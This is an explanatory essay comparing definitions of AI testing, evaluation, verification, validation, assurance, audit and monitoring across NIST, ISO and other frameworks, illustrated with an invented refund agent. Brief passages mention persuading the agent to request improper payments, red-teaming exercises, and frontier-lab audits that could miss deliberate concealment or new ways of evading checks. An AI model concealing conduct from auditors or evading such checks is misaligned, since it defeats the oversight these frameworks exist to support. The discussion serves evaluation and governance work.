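The objection is stronger for exploratory work. Suppose two engineers spend an afternoon finding out what the refund agent does when a customer writes in verse or sends a photograph of the wrong receipt. They have no criteria in advance and no fixed method, so their work would not count as evaluation under NIST's definition. It would not count as testing either, because testing has to follow a specified procedure. Yet it may reveal a fault that nobody had thought to write a criterion for.

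Hugging Face also wanted a clearer distinction between software testing, which it described as checking deterministic outputs against specifications, and AI evaluation, which must handle probabilistic and context-dependent behaviour. This distinction would conflict with NIST's hierarchy, in which testing is a way of evaluating any system. It also makes ordinary software sound more predictable than it is, since engineers have long tested programs whose results depend on timing or network traffic. NIST addresses the difference by warning that AI evaluations will often find tendencies or likelihoods instead of definite answers.

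NIST already planned to define "validity", broadly whether a method measures what it is supposed to, and "reliability", whether repeated measurements agree. Hugging Face's other main request was that NIST treat two problems with benchmarks as threats to validity: contamination, when test questions leak into a model's training data, and saturation, when most systems score so highly that the benchmark can't separate them. These additions would be useful, although "validity" is easy to confuse with "validation". A set of test requests can have high validity because it closely resembles what customers ask, and the agent can still fail validation on it.

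### The ISO sources

NIST credits its wording for verification and validation to ISO 9000, the name of both a quality management vocabulary and the family of standards it belongs to. The wording matches a clause in ISO 9001, another standard in the family, about what companies must do when they design a product. The clause describes verification by its purpose, which is "to ensure" that the product meets its input requirements.

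ISO 9000 defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology, uses the same definition. This definition differs from NIST's when a system fails. If the refund agent broke the policy in 40 of the 300 runs, the engineers would have done verification in NIST's sense but not in ISO's, because they would not have confirmed that the agent met its requirements. NIST's wording is more practical because the activity is called verification whether or not the system passes.

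ISO/IEC 17000, part of a family of standards on conformity assessment, defines testing as determining characteristics of an object by following a procedure. NIST narrowed this definition by requiring, among other conditions, that the characteristics be measurable and the procedure repeatable.

In its reply, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit that AI companies support, asked NIST to distinguish TEVV during development and deployment from TEVV for conformity assessment. If the standard covers conformity assessment, the Forum wants it to follow guidance from CASCO, the ISO committee responsible for the 17000 family of standards.

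That would introduce a second meaning of verification and validation. ISO/IEC 17000 links validation with plausibility and verification with truthfulness, and its notes apply both to claims. If the shop claims that its agent will make fewer than 1 improper refund in 1,000 next year, checking whether that is plausible would be validation. If it claims that the agent made 12 improper refunds last quarter, checking whether that is true would be verification. Neither use matches the outline's distinction between a specification and an intended use. NIST has avoided the conflict so far by taking testing from one ISO family and verification and validation from another, but a standard that also covered conformity assessment would have to address it.

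### What is under evaluation?

The Frontier Model Forum also noted that the outline refers to both AI models and AI systems without explicitly defining either. A system usually adds safeguards to a model, so the two can behave differently. If a customer persuades the refund agent's model to request a $400 payment and the payment filter blocks it, the model has broken the policy but the system has not. Two evaluators could therefore both use NIST's definition of "verification" and reach opposite results because one examined the model and the other the system.

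NIST initially offered four topics for draft standards, according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of its AI standards group. One topic was concepts and terms for the structure of AI systems and the people involved in them. NIST left this topic for a possible extension and chose two others for the pilot: documentation, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

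The Forum's main concern was general-purpose AI. It contrasted this with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose inputs, outputs and risks are fairly well understood. Developers of a general-purpose model can't specify its capabilities and risks nearly as well in advance. This makes both of NIST's goals harder to apply, because verification needs a specification and validation needs an intended use. The refund shop can supply both for its agent, but the company that trained the model may have only a partial specification and thousands of possible uses.

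### "Red teaming" and "test data"

NIST acknowledges that people use some of these terms inconsistently. It singles out "red teaming", noting that some common uses conflict with other uses in AI and in other fields. NIST says in the outline that the draft will avoid such inconsistencies, but it doesn't describe the competing uses there or choose between them. It also doesn't list "red teaming" among the terms it firmly plans to define, although it may add others.

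NIST considers some double meanings harmless as long as readers can tell them apart. In machine learning, "test data" and "test time" often refer to running a system on inputs that were not used to train it, while NIST's outline covers testing as a form of evaluation. NIST's view seems right for "test data", which few people would mistake for a claim that somebody had tested a product.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements of its intended use, but it defines validation data as data for comparing candidate models. The standard therefore provides a basis for two conflicting senses of "the agent was validated".

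### From a NIST draft to an ISO/IEC standard

NIST can't make its definitions international by itself. The outline belongs to its "zero drafts" project, in which it prepares proposals for other organisations to turn into standards. The route has five steps:

1. NIST publishes an outline and invites comments.
2. It writes a full draft and revises it after further comments.
3. It submits the result to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
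4. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the draft to SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI.
5. SC 42 decides whether to accept the project, and national delegations then negotiate the text.

NIST expects to have no more influence over the last step than a typical contributor, so the definitions could change a great deal. The finished standard would be voluntary unless a law or contract required its use.

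The TEVV draft is still at the second step. In early November 2026, the project's page had a full public draft of NIST's documentation standard but only the outline for TEVV. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) dates that outline to 29 July 2025. Dunietz says the current task is to turn the outlines and the feedback into concrete text. A consortium that NIST expanded in May 2026 has a task group for the TEVV draft, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

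ISO normally gives a project 18 to 36 months. Even if NIST finished its draft in the first half of 2027 and SC 42 accepted it quickly, publication before 2029 would be surprising. But NIST plans to submit the draft at an advanced stage, which might shorten the negotiations.

Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, praised NIST's process as a way to produce voluntary standards grounded in industry expertise. But the process is slow, and NIST started the project partly to keep up with the pace of AI. Until the standards are ready, organisations that check agents have to choose their own definitions.

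Some governments are also working on shared practice. In July 2026, a network of institutes from ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members also discussed open questions in evaluating agents.

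### The TEVV-Athlon framework

NIST published a second document on TEVV, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), in August 2026, while the standard was still an outline. The framework is a draft method for designing an assessment, and it covers agentic systems as well as simpler models. Each assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts an organisation wants to measure.

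*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the method's four stages. The examples are invented.

| Stage | What the refund shop might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | State that only people entitled to a refund should receive one |
| Define and construct | Decide to measure how often impostors succeed, and design exercises to find out |
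| Apply and measure | Run the exercises and record the results |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Decide what the results imply for real customers, and what they leave unknown |

The framework and the outline both start from the organisation's objectives, and neither prescribes a list of tests that every AI system must pass. The outline describes TEVV as finding out how far something meets defined objectives, but the framework's abstract describes it as providing evidence that a system can meet goals "while minimizing negative impacts". The abstract's description more clearly includes people whom the organisation's objectives might overlook, such as a customer who loses a refund because the agent can't read a foreign receipt.

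The abstract also uses "tested" more loosely than the outline does, describing a TEVV-Athlon as an assessment in which systems "are tested via a set of Events and Tools". If one of the shop's events were a round of customer interviews, they would be part of testing in this sense. Under the outline, they would be a different method of evaluation unless they followed a strictly specified procedure and measured something.

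NIST asked for comments on six matters. The first was the definitions and uses of "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification", along with other measurement terms and sources for defining them. NIST was evidently still open to changing the definitions a year after the outline. The comment period closed on 6 October.

Marks, who advises companies on risk and compliance, warns them not to aim for a statement that a system has "passed TEVV". The warning fits the framework because each organisation chooses its own objectives and measures. If the refund shop told its bank that the agent had passed, the bank would still have to ask what the shop had wanted to learn and what it had left out. Marks also reports that the draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can become less reliable once people make it their target. This could happen to a label such as "TEVV complete"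 if buyers began to demand it.

### Earlier official definitions

Several official glossaries are older than the outline. NIST's 2023 glossary of trustworthy AI collects definitions from existing publications. It often lists several for one term, which helps readers recognise a usage, but it doesn't select one. That same year, the European Union and the United States published a joint list of 65 AI terms as a common reference. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, defined assurance in a report on AI accountability.

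The table compares definitions of four words whose meanings vary most between communities.

| Term | Entry in NIST's outline | Entry in ISO/IEC 22989 | A definition from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | None | None | NTIA: the product of practices that give justified confidence that a system works in context as claimed |
| Audit | None | None | ISO 9000: a systematic, independent and documented process for determining how far criteria are met |
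| Evaluation | Determining whether, or how far, something meets criteria | None | ISO/IEC/IEEE's software vocabulary: systematically determining how far something meets its criteria |
| Monitoring | None | None, although one stage of the life cycle is "operation and monitoring" | ISO 9000: determining the status of a system, process or activity |

Official bodies largely agree on what evaluation means. NTIA's definition of assurance also resembles the engineering one, since both rest on justified confidence in a claim, but NTIA's is specific to AI systems and concerns whether they are trustworthy in their setting.

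The missing definitions of audit and monitoring are more serious gaps, because NIST could have taken both from ISO 9000, which it already uses. ISO 9000 requires an audit to be independent but doesn't require an outside firm, so the shop's two employees could conduct one if they had no responsibility for the agent. Its definition of monitoring is simple and applies whether or not the system is in service, unlike the one in NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring. That report counts evaluation as an example of monitoring once a system is at least partly in operation, while NIST's outline treats evaluation as the general concept that includes monitoring. A company that followed both documents would have conflicting classifications of the two terms.

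NIST has continued to produce glossaries. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, with a glossary meant to help establish a "common language". The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which the announcement calls "Agentic SI Systems", using "SI" in place of "AI". Comments are open until 18 December.

A September executive order directed federal agencies to write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", but some still use the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's AI topic page, started in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. Its page on *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* keeps "AI" in the title but uses "SI" in the text.

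AI developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, so the order has created a jingle, one name for two different things. The refund agent would be an SI system under the government's usage even if it could only issue refunds. Anyone searching for official definitions needs to try both "AI" and "SI", because a search for "AI" alone could miss the newest drafts.

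### The refund agent's six checks

NIST's four terms work well for some of the shop's checks and poorly for others.

| Check | Description in NIST's terms | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Release suite | Evaluation by testing, for verification or validation | Nothing important |
| Adversarial exercise | Evaluation by a method other than testing, if the team sets criteria first | The attempt to make the agent fail |
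| Payment filter | Engineers can verify the filter, but its check on each payment is not verification of the agent | The power to stop a payment |
| Weekly log review | Evaluation of 50 trajectories against a checklist | The repeated observation of a live system |
| Outside examination | Evaluation against the refund policy | The examiner's independence |
| Written argument | None of the four terms fits | The reasoning from evidence to a claim |

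NIST's definition of testing requires a repeatable procedure, so it excludes a red-teaming exercise in which five people improvise for a week, even though most people call red teaming a kind of testing. If the team's successful attacks were saved and rerun against every new version, those runs would be testing. The distinction is useful because a falling success rate on the saved attacks would show that the developers had fixed known faults, but only a new exercise could find others.

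Monitoring fits less well. NIST recognises that evaluation results go out of date and suggests that some plans should include "continuous evaluation or regular re-evaluation". This covers the weekly log review, but evaluation requires criteria, so it doesn't cover an engineer who watches response times and refund totals without any threshold in mind. Hugging Face asked NIST to distinguish continuous evaluation from a single assessment and to have organisations decide how often to re-evaluate. This would help with the log review but not with the engineer's monitoring.

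The payment filter needs a term that makes clear it can refuse a payment. That power is the bank's main reason for having the filter. Verification in the outline compares the outputs of design and development with their requirements, and a $60 refund is not such an output. "Evaluation" could describe the filter's decision, because the filter applies a written rule to the payment, but the word doesn't convey the power to refuse it. ISO 9000's definition of monitoring doesn't include the power to intervene either.

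Assurance is missing for another reason. The outline refers to "TEVV and assurance activities" and to "high assurance engagements", but it never explains how assurance relates to the other four terms. It does say that many TEVV engagements are meant to build trust or provide evidence, so assurance could be their purpose rather than another kind of evaluation in the hierarchy. In its written argument, the shop cites the release suite, the adversarial exercise and the log reviews, and NIST's terms cover all three. The regulator also has to judge whether 300 scripted requests are a good enough guide to next month's customers, and the outline has no term for that step.

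## Would one glossary be enough?

NIST could fill these gaps by defining assurance, audit and monitoring alongside its four terms. If everyone who checks agents adopted the expanded glossary, the bank could compare reports from two shops without first asking what each meant by "monitoring". The refund shop's contract with the bank could cite the glossary instead of defining each word. Authors would use the same keywords, so searching for the term for an activity would find most new papers on it.

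Atherton, Schwartz and Fontana, who wrote NIST's 2023 glossary, hoped that a common language would make discussions of AI more effective and efficient. In Houghton and King's survey of UK managers, 31 per cent named the lack of international standardisation as a barrier to understanding the terminology, 26 per cent named the lack of clear definitions in the UK, and only 6 per cent saw no barriers. These answers show that managers find the terms difficult, but nobody tested whether a glossary would help them understand a report.

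### What a glossary can't change

A glossary can copy a legal definition but can't replace it. The first edition of the *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a joint list of 65 terms hosted by NIST, stayed within that limit. It did not aim for complete harmonisation, and it left out terms that lawmakers were still defining. The second edition added 13 terms and amended 24 of the original 65.

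Industries would probably keep their own terms too. Houghton and King concluded that differences between sectors made wide adoption of the same term unlikely. Even if every author followed the glossary in new papers, those already in the databases would still contain the old terms.

A glossary can also combine definitions from sources that disagree. The Australian Government's *Terms and definitions* takes "assurance" from the UK government and "AI agent" from ISO. Its entry for assurance uses the word "evaluating" and describes the overall aim, which is to "verify and attest or assert" that the system operates as intended. A reader who looks up "assurance" therefore has to know what "evaluate" and "verify" mean, and the UK government and ISO have no joint definition of either word.

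The problem is easier to fix in a single document. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that people call an AI system "end-to-end" both when one component does all the work and when several separately trained components do it in turn. They advise writers to avoid the term or state its meaning each time. The shop could do the same with "monitoring" in its next report to the bank, without waiting for anyone else to agree. The Brookings workshop's organisers warned of fixing a definition of "agent" that suits only today's systems, and this approach also avoids that danger.

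### A scale of confidence

Another approach is to tell readers how far they can rely on a check, whatever its name. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the companies that build frontier models. At higher levels, the auditors check more for themselves and rely less on what the company tells them. The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, so an auditor could in principle have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

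| Level and duration | Access | Evidence | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through a software interface, including its written reasoning, and a limited amount of internal information | The auditors' own tests for dangerous abilities, some red teaming, company statements and interviews with key staff | How much internal information is enough |
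| AAL-2, moderate assurance: months | A partial view inside key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety cases and past incidents | Repeats of some of the company's evaluations, extensive red teaming, decision records and interviews across departments | How large the samples must be |
| AAL-3, high assurance: several years | A full view of all models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Continuous automated monitoring, detailed accounts of computing use and review of major decisions as they happen | Which changes are big enough to lower the certificate |
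| AAL-4, very high assurance: continuous | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Checks on the hardware, rewards for whistleblowers and attacks on the checking methods themselves | "Very high assurance", which the auditing literature does not define well |

The most useful part describes what the auditors could miss at each level, so a reader learns more from "AAL-2" on a report than from "independent evaluation". At AAL-1 the auditors could miss deliberate concealment or a gap between the company's documents and its practice. At AAL-2 they should catch cherry-picked results but could miss problems in whatever they did not sample. At AAL-3 they should find most concealment, provided the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Even at AAL-4 they could miss a completely new way of evading the checks.

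Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but leave open who should have to meet the higher levels.

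Each level combines duration, access, methods and independence, and an audit may meet a level's standard on one of these but not another. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, but that level also calls for records of computing use and interviews with staff in several departments. It is unclear how to grade an audit that is long enough but lacks those records. These four levels, like the accountants' two levels of assurance, have no percentages attached.

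The scale still depends on disputed terms. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. In NIST's outline, verification is instead a kind of evaluation. For Brundage and colleagues, an assessment can involve evaluation, verification or both, and an audit is one kind of assessment. They acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

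Even the scale's name, "AI Assurance Level" (AAL), has more than one meaning. After writing most of the paper, Brundage and colleagues discovered that someone had already used the term for something very different. "AAL" also stands for "Authenticator Assurance Level", a term from computer security.

The scale covers companies that develop frontier systems, not those that only deploy them, so it doesn't apply to the refund shop. But the shop's outside firm could borrow the practice of stating what examiners took on trust. It might report that it compared three months of records with the refund policy and relied on the shop's word that the records were complete.

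### A question for each word

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, pair each of four words with a question about an agent:

- Evaluation: what happened?
- Governance: what should happen?
- Orchestration: what may happen now?
- Assurance: how can someone later prove that claim?

Orchestration here means the software that coordinates the agent's steps and manages its permissions and requests for approval. At the shop, the weekly log review would be evaluation, the refund policy would be governance and the payment filter would be part of orchestration. The records that let an outsider check whether the filter worked would belong to assurance.

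This scheme places the payment filter more clearly than NIST's four terms do, because it covers the power to stop a payment. However, the bank would have to call the filter "orchestration", a word that none of the shop's teams used. The scheme also has no separate question for monitoring, validation, verification or audit. Proving later that a refund followed the rules is only part of what the engineers mean by assurance, which can also concern the next six months.

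Koch and Wellbrock's main practical tool is a test for deciding where to apply a requirement. The table shows the test applied to the shop's rule that a member of staff must approve any refund above $100.

| Property | Question | Answer for the $100 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Can the system detect the event before or as it happens? | Yes, the payment system receives the amount before it pays |
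| Decidability | Is the rule clear enough for a program to apply? | Yes, the program compares two numbers and looks for an approval |
| Timeliness | Can the system intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task? | Yes, a refund can wait a few hours |
| Attestability | If enforcement is imperfect, can people reconstruct what happened? | Yes, if the log shows who approved the refund and what they approved |

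Writing O, D, T and A for the four properties, Koch and Wellbrock give two rules for placing a requirement r:

runtime candidate(r) ⇐ O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r)

assurance-first(r) ⇐ A(r) ∧ ¬(O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If the first three answers are yes, a program can enforce the requirement during the run. If at least one of them is no but the evidence would survive, people should rely mainly on checking the requirement afterwards. For the $100 rule, the first three answers are yes, so it belongs in the payment filter.

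The fourth answer still matters for the $100 rule. The filter may have worked, but if the log contains only the word "approved", the shop can't show who gave the approval. Koch and Wellbrock describe a similar failure in an agent that buys supplies for a company. They propose a minimum record for any action that changes something outside the agent. For a $150 refund, the record would include the agent's authority, the version of the rule, the state of the order at the time, the exact payment requested, the approval and the resulting transaction number.

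A requirement to treat customers fairly would probably fail on decidability, because people disagree about what is fair. Koch and Wellbrock would leave it to human judgement, supported by later audits. In their scheme, requirements that nobody can observe during a run or reconstruct afterwards have to be met through the system's design or the choice of supplier.

The boundaries between these options are less clear than the formulas suggest. A fairness requirement with good records fits the formula for "assurance-first", but the worked example puts such a requirement under human judgement. The formulas also allow only yes or no, but the same example rates one rule's attestability as "medium". Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that placement involves judgement and say future work should test whether different people reach the same answers.

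The framework rests on 24 hand-picked sources, 15 of them research papers and nine official documents. Each source had to help answer at least one of four questions: what people measure, what obligations exist, where control applies and what evidence later proves compliance. Those questions are close to the four in the framework, so it is unsurprising that the sources fit. The framework also relies mainly on public summaries of the ISO standards and involved no new experiments. The placement test is a sensible checklist for the shop's engineers, but there is no evidence yet that other fields would adopt its meanings of the four words.

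### Translation between vocabularies

A translation tool would show how terms from different fields correspond, so each field could keep its own. Houghton and King found broad support for such a tool among their interviewees, who thought it could clarify how terms relate. In the survey, 50 per cent wanted it to include definitions, 49 per cent wanted the terminology of standards, and 43 per cent wanted regulatory principles.

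Respondents agreed much less about its format. An interactive tool based on regulatory principles was the first choice of 26 per cent, while a glossary and a tool organised around the stages of AI development drew 21 per cent each. Some business leaders also worried that if an official tool listed a technique, firms would think they had to use it. The refund shop might look up "red teaming" in a government tool and conclude that the law required it to hire attackers. Labelling each entry to show whether any law requires the technique would reduce that risk, but someone would have to keep the labels up to date for every country.

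In November 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that it was developing a "Terminology Tool for Responsible AI" and had begun work with NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory. DSIT said it was unlikely that all parties would adopt standardised language in the near future, so the tool was meant to help them understand each other in the meantime. It would define terms used in the UK and other jurisdictions and explain how they were related. DSIT intended it to become a global reference in the longer term.

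The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) does not appear to have released the tool. Its 2025 roadmap doesn't mention the tool, which is also not among the four immediate actions listed in *One year on* (2026), techUK's notice for a September event about the roadmap's progress.

Smaller translations exist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes a "crosswalk" as a document that shows how following one framework can help a user meet the criteria of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists several, including one from April 2024 on the terminology of NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Levene and colleagues compare the terms that four AI frameworks use for principles and guidance.

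Crosswalks become hard to maintain as the number of vocabularies grows. Connecting every pair among six vocabularies would take 15 crosswalks. If each vocabulary instead had a translation into the same plain descriptions of activities, six translations would be enough.

### The UK consortium

The UK's AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium might seem the natural body for this work. DSIT convened it in June 2026 for an initial year, and BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. The National Physical Laboratory, DSIT's partner on the planned terminology tool, is a member.

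The consortium's tasks don't include a glossary or terminology tool. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out five areas of work: skills; ethics and registration; access to information; data standards and international interoperability; and the growth of the profession. Each area has a first-year deliverable, such as a skills framework or a voluntary code of ethics. None appears to have been published by early December.

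Some of this work could still indirectly settle what the terms mean. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) lists unclear role definitions among the gaps that hold back people who work in responsible AI. A framework that lists the skills an AI auditor needs will have to describe what an AI auditor does. The consortium will also consider the difference between internal and third-party assurance, on which accountants and the UK government disagree.

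BCS has not settled on one definition of assurance. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* follows the UK government's definition, in which assurance includes communicating the findings. Its page on the five areas of work describes processes and practices for assessing a system but doesn't mention communication. If the shop's engineers tested the agent and told nobody the result, their work could be assurance under the second definition but not the first.

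### Six checks without the disputed words

Even without a translation tool, the shop can describe each check by its object, time, assessor, criteria, evidence and consequence, much as NIST sorted its open questions on monitoring under who, what, when, why and how. The table does this for the refund agent, using invented details where the earlier examples gave none.

| Check | Object | Time | Assessor | Criteria | Evidence | Consequence |
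|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release suite | A new version of the agent | Before it goes live | The shop's engineers | At least 98 per cent of requests handled correctly | Scores from 300 scripted requests | The shop releases the version or holds it back |
| Adversarial exercise | The agent and its payment limits | One week before launch | Five people acting as dishonest customers | No improper refund | A record of each attempt | Engineers repair the faults |
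| Payment filter | Each payment the agent requests | Before the money leaves | A program | The limits on amount and approval | The request and the program's decision | The program releases or blocks the payment |
| Weekly log review | 50 trajectories from live service | At the end of each week | Two employees | A checklist | Marks and notes | Engineers correct the agent |
| Outside examination | Three months of refund records | After the three months | An independent firm | The refund policy | A report on how far the records comply | The bank decides whether to ask for changes |
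| Written argument | The claim that the agent is safe enough to handle money | Before the regulator's decision | The regulator, using the shop's document | Whether the evidence supports the claim | The other five checks and the assumptions behind them | The regulator accepts the claim or asks for more |

The bank can now tell the payment filter from the weekly log review even if the shop calls both "monitoring", and the regulator can see when several teams' reports describe the same 300 requests. They can do this without adopting each other's terms.

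The descriptions are longer than a single word, and they are only as reliable as the person who writes them. Because "independent" has no fixed meaning, the shop should also state who paid the firm and who could change its findings. Even a complete description doesn't make a check good. The release suite's description could have every column filled in even if the suite used requests that no real customer would send.

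Descriptions help much less with keyword searches. A researcher at the bank can't find papers on payment filters by typing "a program that can block a payment before the money leaves", because few abstracts contain that phrase and its separate words are too common to be much use. The description helps the researcher decide which papers in a list are relevant, but it doesn't retrieve a paper that uses an unexpected term.

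To find papers, the researcher still needs to search for as many of the disputed terms as possible. A translation tool could help by listing them under each activity. The entry for blocking an agent's step might include "runtime monitor", "guardrail", "runtime verification" and "runtime enforcement", which the researcher could join with OR and paste into a database search. The entry would need regular additions because authors keep inventing names, and the search would still return papers that use those terms for something else.

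Databases could instead label each paper by the six attributes, regardless of the words its authors used. This would make old papers easier to find as well as new ones, but someone would have to read every paper and label it consistently. Mirto and colleagues' two reviewers did not always label papers consistently, even with a codebook and only five subjects.
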